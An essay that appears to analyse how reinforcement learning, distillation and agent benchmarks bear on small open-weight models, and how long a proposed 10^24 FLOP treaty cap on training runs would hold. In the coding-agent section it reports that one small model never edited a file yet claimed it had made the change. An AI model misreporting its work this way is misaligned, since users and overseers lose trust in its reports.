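Distillation and reinforcement learning don't increase how much a model can store. In DeepSeek's distillation experiment, small student models kept much more of R1's performance on mathematics than of its performance on science questions. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports a similar contrast between two versions of the same large model. The version trained only with reinforcement learning had a competitive programming rating of 1,444, and the finished model reached 2,029. Their scores on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, were nearly the same, at 30.3% and 30.1%.

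Search tools are the better substitute, because the model can look up facts instead of storing them. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents*, Jayadas, Plaat and colleagues (2026) trained a 0.8-billion-parameter Qwen model to search Wikipedia while answering questions. Its average share of exactly correct answers on seven tests rose from 9.2% to 35.2%. A full training run cost $120 to $140 in rented compute.

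The model still got almost two-thirds of the answers wrong under this strict scoring, so access to an encyclopedia doesn't make a very small model reliable. Many of the questions require several searches, and the model has to read one page before it knows what to look up next. Search also can't help if the model doesn't realise that an obscure fact is relevant. However, poor recall of published facts should rarely hold back a follower with a much larger model and internet access.

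### When reinforcement learning fails in small models

Reinforcement learning builds on a model's occasional successes, and a small model may have almost none. GRPO, a widely used method from DeepSeek, compares the reward for each attempt at a question with the rewards for the model's other attempts:

advantage = (reward − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

Training reinforces attempts that earn more than the mean reward for their question. If every attempt fails, no reward is above the mean, and the model learns nothing from that question. With five attempts per question, a model that succeeds 20% of the time learns from about 67% of questions, compared with about 5% for a model that succeeds 1% of the time.

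DeepSeek ran into such a limit in its work on R1. Reinforcement learning brought no meaningful gains on AIME, a mathematics competition, when the team started from a dense base model with 7 billion parameters or a mixture-of-experts model with 16 billion. The method worked with larger base models.

*You Need Reasoning to Learn Reasoning* (2025) describes a more extreme failure when models are trained without an answer key. Such training raised a 7-billion-parameter Qwen base model's score on a mathematics test from 58% to as much as 75%. A 0.5-billion-parameter version started at 23%, and its score fell under one method and collapsed under another. Its attempts often included no correct answer, so it was trained on its own wrong answers as if they were right.

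Larger models have an advantage even when small ones can learn. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (2026), models with 7 billion parameters learned faster and more steadily than models with 1.5 billion or 3 billion, and the gap in success rates widened during training. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) found that larger models also learn mathematics more efficiently, but each increase in size helps less than the one before.

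These results don't establish a fixed minimum model size. The Qwen model that learned to search has 0.8 billion parameters, and Jayadas and colleagues trained it without a larger teacher, which earlier attempts below 1 billion parameters had needed. Giving partial credit for answers that shared words with the correct one worked better than rewarding only exact matches, even when the team scored the models on exact matches. Partial credit distinguishes nearly correct attempts from useless ones. However, Alibaba had already post-trained the starting model and hasn't said how, so a larger model may have helped at that stage.

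*Tiny Model, Big Logic* (2025) provides stronger evidence against a high minimum model size for mathematics. Its model, VibeThinker-1.5B, has 1.5 billion parameters, compared with DeepSeek-R1's 671 billion, but scored slightly higher on AIME 2024 (80.3% to 79.8%). On GPQA Diamond, it scored only 46.7% to R1's 71.5%. The AIME result reflects the whole training process, so it doesn't show that reinforcement learning alone would have been enough.

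Even that lower score would have been surprising a year or two earlier. In Epoch AI's data on models from 2023 and 2024, most models trained with less than 10^24 FLOP did little better than guessing on GPQA Diamond. Above that level, each tenfold increase in compute added about 12 points. GPT-4's June 2023 version scored 33%. The apparent threshold at 10^24 FLOP reflected the methods of the time. VibeThinker's base model fell below it if Alibaba trained it on as much text as its other Qwen2.5 models, which would have taken roughly 2 × 10^23 FLOP, about a hundredth of GPT-4's compute.

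Distillation can help a small model succeed often enough for reinforcement learning to work. According to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), small models that DeepSeek distilled using about 800,000 selected examples did better than small models it trained directly with reinforcement learning. A follower with access to a paused model can distill from it, then continue with reinforcement learning. Without a teacher, the follower can start with easier problems, give partial credit or use more compute to make more attempts per question. With 64 attempts per question instead of five, a model that succeeds 1% of the time would solve almost half of the questions at least once.

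Most of the failures above involve models that are small by the standards of current followers. Training a dense model with 7 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10^23 FLOP, less than a fifth of the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3. But the size a model needs depends on how often it can already complete the task, and may be much larger for projects that take many hours. Even a capable model rarely finishes these, and a single reward at the end gives little information about which steps were right.

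## Small models on long agent tasks

Small open-weight models can now match GPT-5 on tasks that take one or two tool calls, but most of them almost never finish a task that takes about ten. Much larger open-weight models also fall further behind the frontier as tasks get longer, so small size can't fully explain the widening gap.

In an agent task, a model works towards a goal using tools. It might search a database, edit a file or run a program, then read the result and choose its next action. Fixing a fault in a large program can take hundreds of actions, whereas a multiple-choice question needs one answer.

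### How errors add up over many steps

If a model gets each step right with probability p, and a single wrong step ruins the task, its chance of completing n steps is p^n.

| Reliability per step | Success over 10 steps | Success over 100 steps | Task length with a 50% chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 82% | 13% | 34 steps |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 69 steps |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 693 steps |

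The first two models would score almost the same on a test of single steps, but the second succeeds nearly three times as often over 100 steps. A short benchmark can therefore hide a large difference on long tasks.

Agents can also notice and fix their mistakes, which makes this simple calculation less accurate. If an agent with 99% per-step reliability fixes nine in ten of its errors, only 0.1% of its steps leave an uncorrected error, and its success rate over 100 steps rises from 37% to 90%.

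The formula also treats all tasks of the same length as equally hard, which they aren't. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, reports GPT-5's results on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. METR usually runs each task six times. If GPT-5 had an even chance on every attempt, it would succeed all six times on fewer than 2% of the tasks. Many failures on long tasks must therefore come from something the model consistently can't do, rather than from an occasional slip.

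### AgentFloor, from no tools to about ten calls

*AgentFloor* (Karmakar and Chatterjee, 2026) compared GPT-5 with 16 open-weight models ranging from 0.27 billion to 32 billion parameters. Its 30 tasks form six tiers of five, and each tier adds a new demand. The models work on a fictional database, using eight simple tools for steps such as looking up a record or checking a constraint. A run passes only if the model takes the required actions and gets the final answer right.

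The 16,542 runs include 750 for each open-weight model, split evenly across the tiers, and 274 for GPT-5. The other runs tested changes such as different prompts. The table shows the share of runs that passed.

| What the tier adds | Step limit | GPT-5 | Gemma 4 26B | Best model up to 4 billion parameters | Best open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions without tools | 1 | 80% | 100% | 92% | 100% |
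| One tool call | 2 | 98% | 96% | 96% | 96% |
| Two calls in sequence | 4 | 82% | 72% | 80% | 84% |
| Choosing the next step from a result | 6 | 51% | 59% | 40% | 59% |
| Combining sources that may conflict | 8 | 42% | 32% | 36% | 36% |
| Planning under lasting constraints | 10 | 10% | 0% | 4% | 16% |

The last two columns overstate how well any single model does, because they use the best model in each tier, and that model differs between tiers. Google's Gemma 4 26B scored highest overall among the open-weight models, at about 60%, the same as GPT-5. Run on a Mac, it cost about a fifteenth as much as GPT-5 per completed task.

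That tie is partly due to a single task in the first tier, which accounts for all of GPT-5's failures there. On that task, GPT-5 usually paraphrased a passage in technical terms that the automatic check didn't recognise. Without the first tier, GPT-5 would lead Gemma by about 57% to 53%.

GPT-5's only clear lead over Gemma was in the last tier, where tasks take 8 to 12 tool calls. But it passed only five of 49 runs there (10%), and Mistral's Ministral 3 8B scored 16%. Because each tier has only five tasks, the benchmark is stronger evidence that small models do badly on longer tasks than that GPT-5 does better.

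Compounding errors explain little of the decline. If GPT-5 made every call as reliably as in the single-call tier, it would complete ten calls about 80% of the time. Keeping track of a plan and its constraints is evidently much harder than making the individual calls.

The two models also failed in different ways. In the last tier, GPT-5 stopped early after a few successful calls in 39% of runs, and in another 24% it planned but hardly acted. Gemma ran out of steps in 41% of runs and called tools that don't exist in 36%. Doubling GPT-5's step limit helped on only one task, where its pass rate rose from one in nine to four in nine.

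Some failures came from leaving out a step more than from a lack of ability. On one of the longest tasks, Ministral 3 8B did all the work correctly but never submitted the answer. When Karmakar and Chatterjee added an instruction that it must submit, it went from passing none of five attempts to passing all five. The same instruction did not help four other models, which had failed earlier in the task.

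### Ten attempts at one coding task

Couch (2026), in *8B LLMs can almost do basic agentic coding*, tested small models as coding agents on a laptop. Each model got ten attempts at the same simple refactor (reorganising code without changing what it does). It had to find the right file in a project, edit it and pass the project's tests.

In December 2025, every model that ran comfortably on the laptop failed all its attempts, while frontier models succeeded in 80 to 100% of theirs. By April 2026, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.5 35B A3B each succeeded nine times out of ten. In September, Couch tried five even smaller models:

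| Model | Parameters | Successes in 10 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Granite 4.2 8B | 8 billion | 8 |
| Ornith 1.5 9B | 9 billion | 6 |
| Qwen 3.8 4B Distill | 4 billion | 0 |
| Granite 4.2 3B | 3 billion | 0 |
| LFM 2.5 2.6B | 2.6 billion | 0 |

Granite 8B's score equals that of GPT-4.1, which OpenAI released about 17 months earlier. Eight successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 44 to 97%, so the difference between Granite 8B and Ornith may be chance. But chance almost certainly doesn't explain the difference between eight successes and none, at least on this task.

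Ornith is a good example of recovery from errors. It made 270 tool calls over its ten attempts. Many of its edits broke or duplicated code, but it often kept testing and repaired the damage before it stopped.

The smallest models mostly failed to behave like agents. Granite 3B read files but never edited one, and usually claimed that it had made the change. The Qwen model replied with suggested code without opening the project. Couch had turned off Qwen's reasoning, which had used up the whole output allowance on a short riddle. Couch had also compressed all five models to about four bits per parameter. The full versions might do better.

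### How METR measures the length of tasks

METR measures a model's ability by its time horizon, the length of task it has a 50% chance of completing. Task length is how long a skilled person needs. A model with a two-hour horizon usually finishes a two-hour task several times faster than a person would.

METR first pays professionals in software, machine learning or cybersecurity to do the tasks, and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. It then runs the model on the same tasks and fits a curve:

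chance of success = σ(β × (ln H − ln t))

Here t is the time a task takes a human, H is the model's horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. As in the ECI, σ is an S-shaped curve, so the chance of success is 50% when t equals H.

In May 2026, METR warned that time-horizon measurements above 16 hours were unreliable because it had too few long tasks. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in the version of the test it introduced that year take eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those. The estimates also became more sensitive to how the data were analyzed as models approached the limit. Correcting one statistical mistake lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%, and earlier models' by less, according to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026).

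In November, METR updated its measurements with longer tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that frontier models such as GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles every 3.6 months. At that rate, a model eight months behind the frontier would handle tasks that take a person about eight and a half hours.

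These figures apply to work with a checkable result. When METR asked models to design tests for its own research, its staff judged none of the designs good enough to use. Faisal also cites the writer Ramez Naam, who used companies' internal data to calculate the time horizon for real work at an 80% success rate. He put it at about nine minutes for Google's models and 16 minutes for OpenAI's. Extrapolating from METR's chart gave figures 33 and 41 times higher, respectively.

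### An hour-long horizon for Kimi K2 Thinking

The newest open-weight model among METR's published measurements up to May 2026 was Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, from November 2025, which METR measured on the older version of its test. A commenter on *How far behind are open models* gives the model's horizon as 58 minutes at 50% success and 15 minutes at 80%. The table compares the 50% figure with those of proprietary models on the same version.

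| Model | Released | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 5 minutes | 3 to 10 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 56 minutes | 28 to 94 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 94 minutes | 48 to 165 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 138 minutes | 68 to 281 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | 58 minutes | |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | 173 minutes | 81 to 411 |

Kimi came out a little over eight months after Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had almost the same horizon. The lag is just under seven months if measured from o3, the first proprietary model with a longer horizon than Kimi's.

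The growth trend implies a similar lag. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay on METR's data, estimates that frontier horizons have grown about tenfold a year since 2024. GPT-5's horizon was 2.4 times Kimi's, a gap that takes about four and a half months to close at that rate. Kimi came out three months after GPT-5, so the total lag is about seven and a half months.

Errors in the human times affect every model on the test, so they matter less for a lag than for the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic error in those times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation. Mixing results from the two versions of the test would cause a larger problem, because GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 minutes in the older version to 214 in the newer one,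 while GPT-4's fell.

Kimi's lag of seven to eight months is longer than the four to six months on public benchmarks, but slightly shorter than the eight to ten on private ones. METR's test is one of those private benchmarks, and most of the others use much shorter tasks. So Kimi's result may only reflect that developers of open-weight models couldn't train towards METR's questions, and it doesn't show that these models are especially weak on long tasks.

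### The same models on short and long cyber tasks

A fairer comparison tests the same models on short and long tasks in one field. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), does this for two open-weight models. The short tests are 70 problems, such as finding a flaw in a program, with five attempts at each. The long test is the simulated 32-step attack on a company network that testers also used for Kimi K3. A human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it, and each model got ten runs.

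| Open-weight model | Lag on short tasks | Lag on the long attack |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 4 months | almost 7 months |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 5 months | more than 7 months |

DeepSeek's second figure is a minimum because its model did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had come out seven months earlier and wasn't at the frontier of cyber ability. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 up to the 11th step and then stalled.

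Task length therefore seems to add two or three months to the lag. AISI considers the long test weaker evidence because there are fewer simulated networks than short tasks, though results on the other networks were broadly similar. AISI also can't tell from this test whether a model stalls because it loses track of a long job or because it lacks the skill for a particular step.

A cheap model can make up part of the difference by trying again. louismegatron, in *louismegatron's shortform*, argues from METR's older data that Chinese open-weight models can match American ones of the same date by running twice, and still cost less. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

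1 − (1 − p)^n

If attempts were independent, a second one would raise a 50% success rate to 75%, but they aren't. A model that followed GPT-5's pattern would always succeed on a third of the tasks, always fail on a third and have an even chance on the rest. A second attempt would raise its success rate only from 50% to 58%. Someone also has to recognise which attempt worked, which is hard unless there are tests to run.

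A cap on training runs doesn't limit retries, which can be very cheap. AISI estimates that a full-length run of the simulated attack cost $1.19 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro and about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5. A user could make about 71 attempts with DeepSeek's model for the price of one with Claude, but retrying wouldn't help with a step that DeepSeek's model never gets past.

### A small model is different from a small training budget

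A model's parameter count can be a poor guide to the number of operations needed to train it. The table gives training compute for four kinds of model, calculated as 6 × active parameters × tokens, assuming each is trained on 15 trillion tokens of text.

| Model | Total parameters | Parameters used per token | Pretraining compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B | 26 billion | about 4 billion | 4 × 10^23 FLOP |
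| A dense model with 8 billion parameters | 8 billion | 8 billion | 7 × 10^23 FLOP |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 27 billion | 27 billion | 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 1 trillion | 32 billion | 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP |

Kimi has 37 times as many parameters as the Qwen model but would need only about a fifth more compute. Training the 8-billion-parameter model on 60 trillion tokens would take as much compute as training Kimi. *Kimi K2 Thinking outperforms proprietary models* reports that Kimi cost $4.6 million to train, $1 million less than the figure for DeepSeek-V3. This is consistent with training a large model on a modest budget.

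A gap on long tasks could come from too few parameters, too little total training compute or too little training as an agent. A compute cap directly limits total training compute. It limits the number of parameters only loosely, because a developer can add experts that most tokens don't use. Developers can still improve agent training under the cap.

Parameter count seems to matter most for the smallest models. Granite 8B succeeded where Granite 3B from the same family failed. In AgentFloor, the 0.27-billion-parameter model failed all 750 of its runs, although Google had trained it specifically to call functions. Among larger models, size predicts performance poorly. Ministral 3 14B did worse than the 8-billion-parameter version in every tier. The leading open-weight models are also large. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*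 (scaling01, 2026), yet it completed far fewer steps of the simulated attack than the best US models.

Kimi K2 Thinking completed hour-long tasks even though, on the assumption above, its pretraining took only about a seventh of GPT-4's training compute. Its time horizon was more than ten times as long as GPT-4's, but the improvement is smaller than that ratio suggests, because tasks of different lengths can be almost equally hard. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 26 models on METR's 228 tasks and found that difficulty hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from a 3-minute horizon to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

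The frontier's history also suggests that compute is only part of the explanation. *METR Time Horizons* notes that before 2024, horizons and training compute both grew roughly three to four times a year. Horizon growth then sped up to tenfold a year, while compute costs grew no faster than before. The essay attributed this to reinforcement learning and expected a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, once such training took up a large share of compute. METR's November update still shows a doubling time of 3.6 months, which is equivalent to tenfold growth a year.

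Agent training probably explains much of the gap among larger models. Moonshot's announcement of Kimi K2 Thinking described only changes in post-training, and Artificial Analysis (2025) credited reinforcement learning in particular for recent gains on long tasks with tools. Even a company with plenty of compute can fall behind on such tasks, as Google did with Gemini 2.5 Pro. *tdko's shortform* describes it as otherwise a very good model but notes that its horizon was only 39 minutes, compared with about 90 for o3.

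None of these comparisons changes one factor while holding the other two constant. Larger models also learn long tool-using tasks faster, so a follower with a very small model may gain less from the same agent training.

Agent training takes compute too, and the amount grows with the length of the tasks. Generating a token takes about two FLOP per active parameter. Suppose a developer trains a model the size of Kimi K2 Thinking on 10,000 tasks, with 64 attempts at each. At 2.5 million tokens per attempt, AISI's limit for its short tasks, generating the attempts takes about 10^23 FLOP, or 4% of the pretraining compute in the table. At 100 million tokens per attempt, the limit for the 20-hour attack, generating them takes 4 × 10^24 FLOP, more than all of pretraining.

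The actual compute needed could be much lower, because an agent repeatedly rereads earlier text and can store most of the results instead of recomputing them. Learning from the attempts would take additional compute. Even so, a capped developer could give a model a lot of practice on tasks that take a person an hour or two, but might have to break week-long projects into shorter exercises.

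## How long a limit of 10^24 operations per training run would hold

A ban on training runs above 10^24 FLOP would probably keep new models less capable than the best existing ones for about three to four years, if nobody also restricted research. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) proposes this limit in a draft treaty. Scher and colleagues, who work at MIRI, want to halt progress towards superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than people at every cognitive task), possibly for decades. The US and China would lead the agreement and try to bring in every other country. People could keep using existing models.

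### The three limits and the reasons for them

| Limit | What it covers | Above the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP | Any training run | Needs approval and monitoring |
| 10^23 FLOP | Further training of models that predate the agreement | Banned |
| 10^24 FLOP | Any training run | Banned |

Scher and colleagues would rather limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, and nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model would need. They chose 10^24 FLOP because they expected models below that level to be safe with the methods of 2025, and because it left some room for methods to improve. Several strong models of the time were only slightly above the limit. By the paper's figures, DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, DeepSeek-R1 4 × 10^24 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B 5 × 10^24. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 also set limits below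 what countries already had, and it made the US and other naval powers scrap dozens of large warships.

The limit of 10^23 FLOP deals with models that already exist. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10^24 FLOP, and many of them have probably been openly released. A treaty can't stop people from running the released models, but it can prohibit large modifications. DeepSeek-V3's post-training took about 0.2% of its GPU-hours, or roughly 7 × 10^21 FLOP. The limit would allow about 15 times as much, which is generous by older standards. Agent training would reach the limit sooner, since practice on 10,000 tasks could take 10^23 FLOP for a model the size of Kimi K2 Thinking.

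Sixteen H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, need around a week at full speed to perform 10^22 operations, so hobbyists are unlikely to cross the lowest limit by accident. Models trained with that much compute had so far seemed harmless. By monitoring runs above that limit, inspectors would also learn whether methods were still improving despite the agreement.

The draft counts reinforcement learning and fine-tuning as training, and it counts 8-bit operations in full. Developers who want to use between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP must open their code and data to review, obtain written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors, and use only techniques on an approved list. The draft therefore restricts methods as well as compute, and whether it needs to depends on what the compute limit would achieve alone.

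### The largest training runs of 2026

The largest known training run is xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, according to Epoch AI. That is about 500 times the proposed limit. Epoch AI based the estimate on 246 million H100-hours, a figure it worked out from details of Grok 3's training and an assumption about how much xAI scaled it up. If the chips ran at 40% of their top 16-bit speed, they would have performed only about 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP in that time.

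Grok 4 came out in July 2025, so its record for training compute has stood for almost a year and a half. If the largest run had kept growing fivefold a year, it would now be close to 5 × 10^27 FLOP. Companies may have slowed down or become more secretive. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes growing doubts about scaling inside AI companies after the disappointing release of GPT-4.5 in February 2025.

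Data centres put a rough upper bound on how much computing a company could have done in secret. The largest one that Epoch AI knows of, built by Amazon for Anthropic, has the computing power of about 700,000 H100s. At 40% of top speed, it could perform about 2 × 10^27 operations in three months. *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025) implies a similar figure. It forecast that xAI's Colossus 2 would manage more than 40 GPT-4-scale runs a month by the end of 2026, or over 2.5 × 10^27 operations in three months.

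However, the largest training run doesn't necessarily produce the best model. Claude models advanced the frontier in 2026 with less than 10^26 FLOP, which is under 100× the limit. A reasonable range for the gap between the limit and the frontier is therefore 100× to 2,000×. The largest run anyone has estimated is 500× the limit.

### Years until a capped model matches the frontier

The usual formula, the logarithm of the gap divided by the logarithm of the yearly gain, gives these times:

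| Gap to the limit | 1.9× a year | 3× | 10× | 20× | 60× |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100× | 7.2 years | 4.2 years | 2.0 years | 1.5 years | 1.1 years |
| 500× | 9.7 years | 5.7 years | 2.7 years | 2.1 years | 1.5 years |
| 2,000× | 11.8 years | 6.9 years | 3.3 years | 2.5 years | 1.9 years |

The 1.9× column uses the slower rate expected if most gains depend on scale. This rate corresponds to the 13-month doubling time that James Tillman calculated for a constant 10^18 FLOP, and Patel and Han's experiments gave almost the same rate. Both results come from runs at least 100,000 times smaller than the proposed limit and leave out post-training, so they are a rough guide to progress at 10^24 FLOP.

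The draft assumes progress of 3× a year. That is surprisingly low, since Scher estimated catch-up progress at 20× a year in a separate analysis the same year. The longest comparisons with GPT-4 suggest 5× to 10× a year, which would close a 500× gap in 2.7 to 3.9 years. Those rates fit this case best because developers could still learn from the paused models, unless the agreement left distillation off its list of approved techniques.

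Capped developers who caught up with the paused frontier would not have a more capable system than people can already use. The new danger would come from going past it, which should be slower. But if the paused models made research 1.5 times as fast, a 500× gap would close in 1.8 years, rather than the 2.7 years it would take with algorithmic progress of 10× a year.

Scher and colleagues thought it was not obvious that the models of August 2025 could do much to advance research. They warn that once a model can automate a substantial part of AI development, an agreement would have to control how people use models as well as how they train them, which requires more intrusive monitoring. Claude Opus 5.5's results on choosing experiments suggest that it is now less safe to assume that models can do little to advance research.

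### Models equal to GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3 already fit

Under a limit of 10^24 FLOP, developers could still train a new model as good as GPT-4, and probably one as good as DeepSeek-V3, because they have already trained such models with less.

| Model to match | Released | Training compute | Matched below 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP | By April 2025 (Qwen3-30B-A3B, 7.8 × 10^23) |
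| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP | Probably by April 2026 (Qwen3.5 35B A3B, about 8 × 10^23) |

Training GPT-4 took 21 times as much compute as the limit allows. If algorithmic progress cut the compute needed by a factor of 3 each year, a model within the limit should have matched GPT-4 in December 2025, but Alibaba achieved this at least eight months earlier. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b matched GPT-4 in August 2025 with about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, less than a third of the limit. Both companies had matched GPT-4 within the limit before Scher and colleagues published the draft.

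The evidence for DeepSeek-V3 is less direct. Qwen3.5 35B A3B beat DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a later and stronger version of V3, but the Qwen model's training compute is only an estimate. It has about 3 billion active parameters, so pretraining would stay under 10^24 FLOP on up to about 55 trillion tokens, far more than the 33 trillion that DeepSeek used for V4-Pro. In both rows, the smaller models match the larger ones on overall scores but probably store fewer facts.

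The margin that Scher and colleagues left for better methods has therefore largely gone. If the compute requirement fell fivefold over the past year, as the best available comparison suggests, then a training run of 10^24 FLOP can now achieve what required 5 × 10^24 FLOP when they published. That is as much as gpt-oss-120B used, one of the models they had placed above the limit. To keep the original margin, negotiators would have to set the initial limit at about 2 × 10^23 FLOP.

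The lowest limit would weaken too. With gpt-oss-20b as the starting point, the compute needed to match GPT-4 would fall to 10^22 FLOP by early 2027 if it fell 10× a year, by autumn 2027 at 5× and by autumn 2028 at 3×. These dates are probably too early, because 10^22 FLOP is only enough to train a model with a billion active parameters on about 1.7 trillion tokens. A model that small would have difficulty storing as much knowledge as GPT-4 unless it also had many inactive parameters.

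### Why the draft also restricts research

The agreement's limits could be lowered as methods improved. In an emergency, the head of its technical body could lower them at once, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the US and China both approved it. If algorithmic efficiency rose 3× a year, the 10^24 FLOP limit would have to fall to 10^22 within 4.2 years to keep the abilities developers could reach constant. If it rose 10× a year, the limit would have to fall that far within two years.

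The draft requires monitoring of any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, and that threshold would have to fall as well. With algorithmic progress of 3× a year, it would reach a single H100 after two and a half years, and with 10× a year, after 14 months. If the trend continued, ordinary consumer computers would eventually be powerful enough to train dangerous models. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor those computers and think it would be wrong to try.

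They have two further reasons for restricting research. First, a single discovery can bring years of progress with little warning. They cite an estimate that the transformer cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of progress at the average rate. Second, researchers might find an approach to AI other than deep learning that needs far less compute, in which case limits on training runs would no longer help.

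The compute limits alone would not stop such research. The published experiments behind 24 of the 36 innovations in Barnett's catalogue took less than 10^22 FLOP each, so researchers could have done them without approval. The draft therefore directly restricts research on methods that make general-purpose models more capable or much cheaper to train, on training spread over many sites, and on better AI chips. Research on specific uses such as medical diagnosis would remain allowed, as long as it didn't advance general abilities.

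In *The Closing Window*, Barnett goes further and argues that governments would probably need some restrictions on research to restrain AI for more than a few months. Barnett also co-wrote the draft agreement, so the two papers are not independent support for the same view.

"A few months" looks too short for this limit. Even with algorithmic progress of 60× a year, a 500× gap would take 18 months to close. The claim is more plausible if governments set the cap close to the frontier, since a tenfold gap would close in under seven months at that rate. It could also be right if the dangerous level of ability is well below the paused frontier, because models under the cap would start improving immediately.

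### The case for relying on a hard cap

Forethought uses this draft as its example of a plan that may not need the research ban it includes. The draft justifies the ban with the usual rate of algorithmic progress, 3× a year. That rate would be too high under a hard cap if many past gains depended on training runs getting larger.

Tillman pictures each scale of training as having its own pool of possible improvements. Larger runs open new pools, while researchers gradually explore the old ones. Under a fixed cap, no new pool would open, and good ideas in the existing ones should become harder to find.

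But Tillman points out that if each scale offers different improvements, the number found at earlier scales is weak evidence of how many remain at later ones. Researchers have had only a few years to work at 10^24 FLOP, so many useful ideas may remain there. Even if reinforcement learning depends on scale, as Tillman expects, VibeThinker-1.5B's mathematics results suggest that 10^24 FLOP is enough to get some of its benefits.

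The argument is strongest against the fear that people could train dangerous AI on home computers. If algorithmic efficiency improved 3× a year for ten years, a training run that takes 10^24 FLOP today would take 1.7 × 10^19 FLOP, which one H100 could perform in about 12 hours at 40% of its top speed. At 1.9× a year, the same chip would need almost seven weeks. Both figures extrapolate a trend much further than the evidence allows. If the most valuable methods work only in large runs, the trend may stop long before consumer hardware is enough for such training.

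Much of the disagreement is therefore about how long the halt has to last. A 500× gap lasts five years only if methods improve by no more than about 3.5× a year. At 1.9× or 3× a year, the cap could hold that long without any limit on research. At 10×, the pace of progress would have to fall by almost half on a log scale.

For the limit to hold for twenty years, algorithmic progress could be no faster than about 1.4× a year. It would have to slow by half even from 1.9×, and by 87% from 10×. Some of that slowdown might come from ideas running out, but nobody can count on it. Scher and colleagues accept that a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially, but they want the option of a much longer one because they don't expect anyone to learn quickly how to make superintelligence safe. Given that aim, scale dependence is more a reason to narrow or delay the research restrictions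 than to drop them.

### The costs and difficulties of restricting research

Supporters of the restrictions acknowledge that they have drawbacks. The draft calls the restrictions "controversial and normally a bad idea". The agreement as a whole would mean giving up useful AI abilities, and Scher and colleagues concede that governments could abuse the power to track researchers. They consider the present course more dangerous, because whoever first controlled a superintelligence might gain unrivalled power. They hope the restrictions would do little harm outside AI, but expect that they might have to be fairly broad within the field.

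Someone would also have to decide which work to restrict and update those decisions as the field changed. The draft gives this job to a research division of its technical body. The nearest model is nuclear secrecy. Under the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about nuclear weapons is secret from the moment it is created, even by someone outside government. Courts have not settled whether this is compatible with the constitutional protection of speech, because the government dropped the 1979 case that might have decided it. A less strict precedent is the Asilomar conference of 1975, where biologists agreed to voluntary guidelines that ruled out some especially dangerous experiments with recombinant DNA.

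Verification would rely on interviews with researchers, records of where they work, auditors inside some organisations, and protection for whistleblowers. Whether this is feasible depends on how many people it has to cover. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier models. About 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and tens of millions may have basic technical knowledge of AI. Watching the companies' technical staff seems manageable. The draft acknowledges that a small team working on a different approach with common hardware would be much harder to notice than a large project.

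Barnett adds that researchers could move to countries that don't cooperate, and that states may refuse to open classified programmes to foreign inspectors. Such a refusal would damage trust even if the state had nothing to hide, because its rivals couldn't confirm that.

The draft keeps training runs small, which avoids the problem Forethought sees in plans like *AI 2040*, where new methods become easier to notice as runs grow. The draft is more vulnerable to AI that can do research itself. Barnett expects restrictions on human researchers to become far less effective once such AI exists, and interviews and employment records would reveal little about what the AI was working on.
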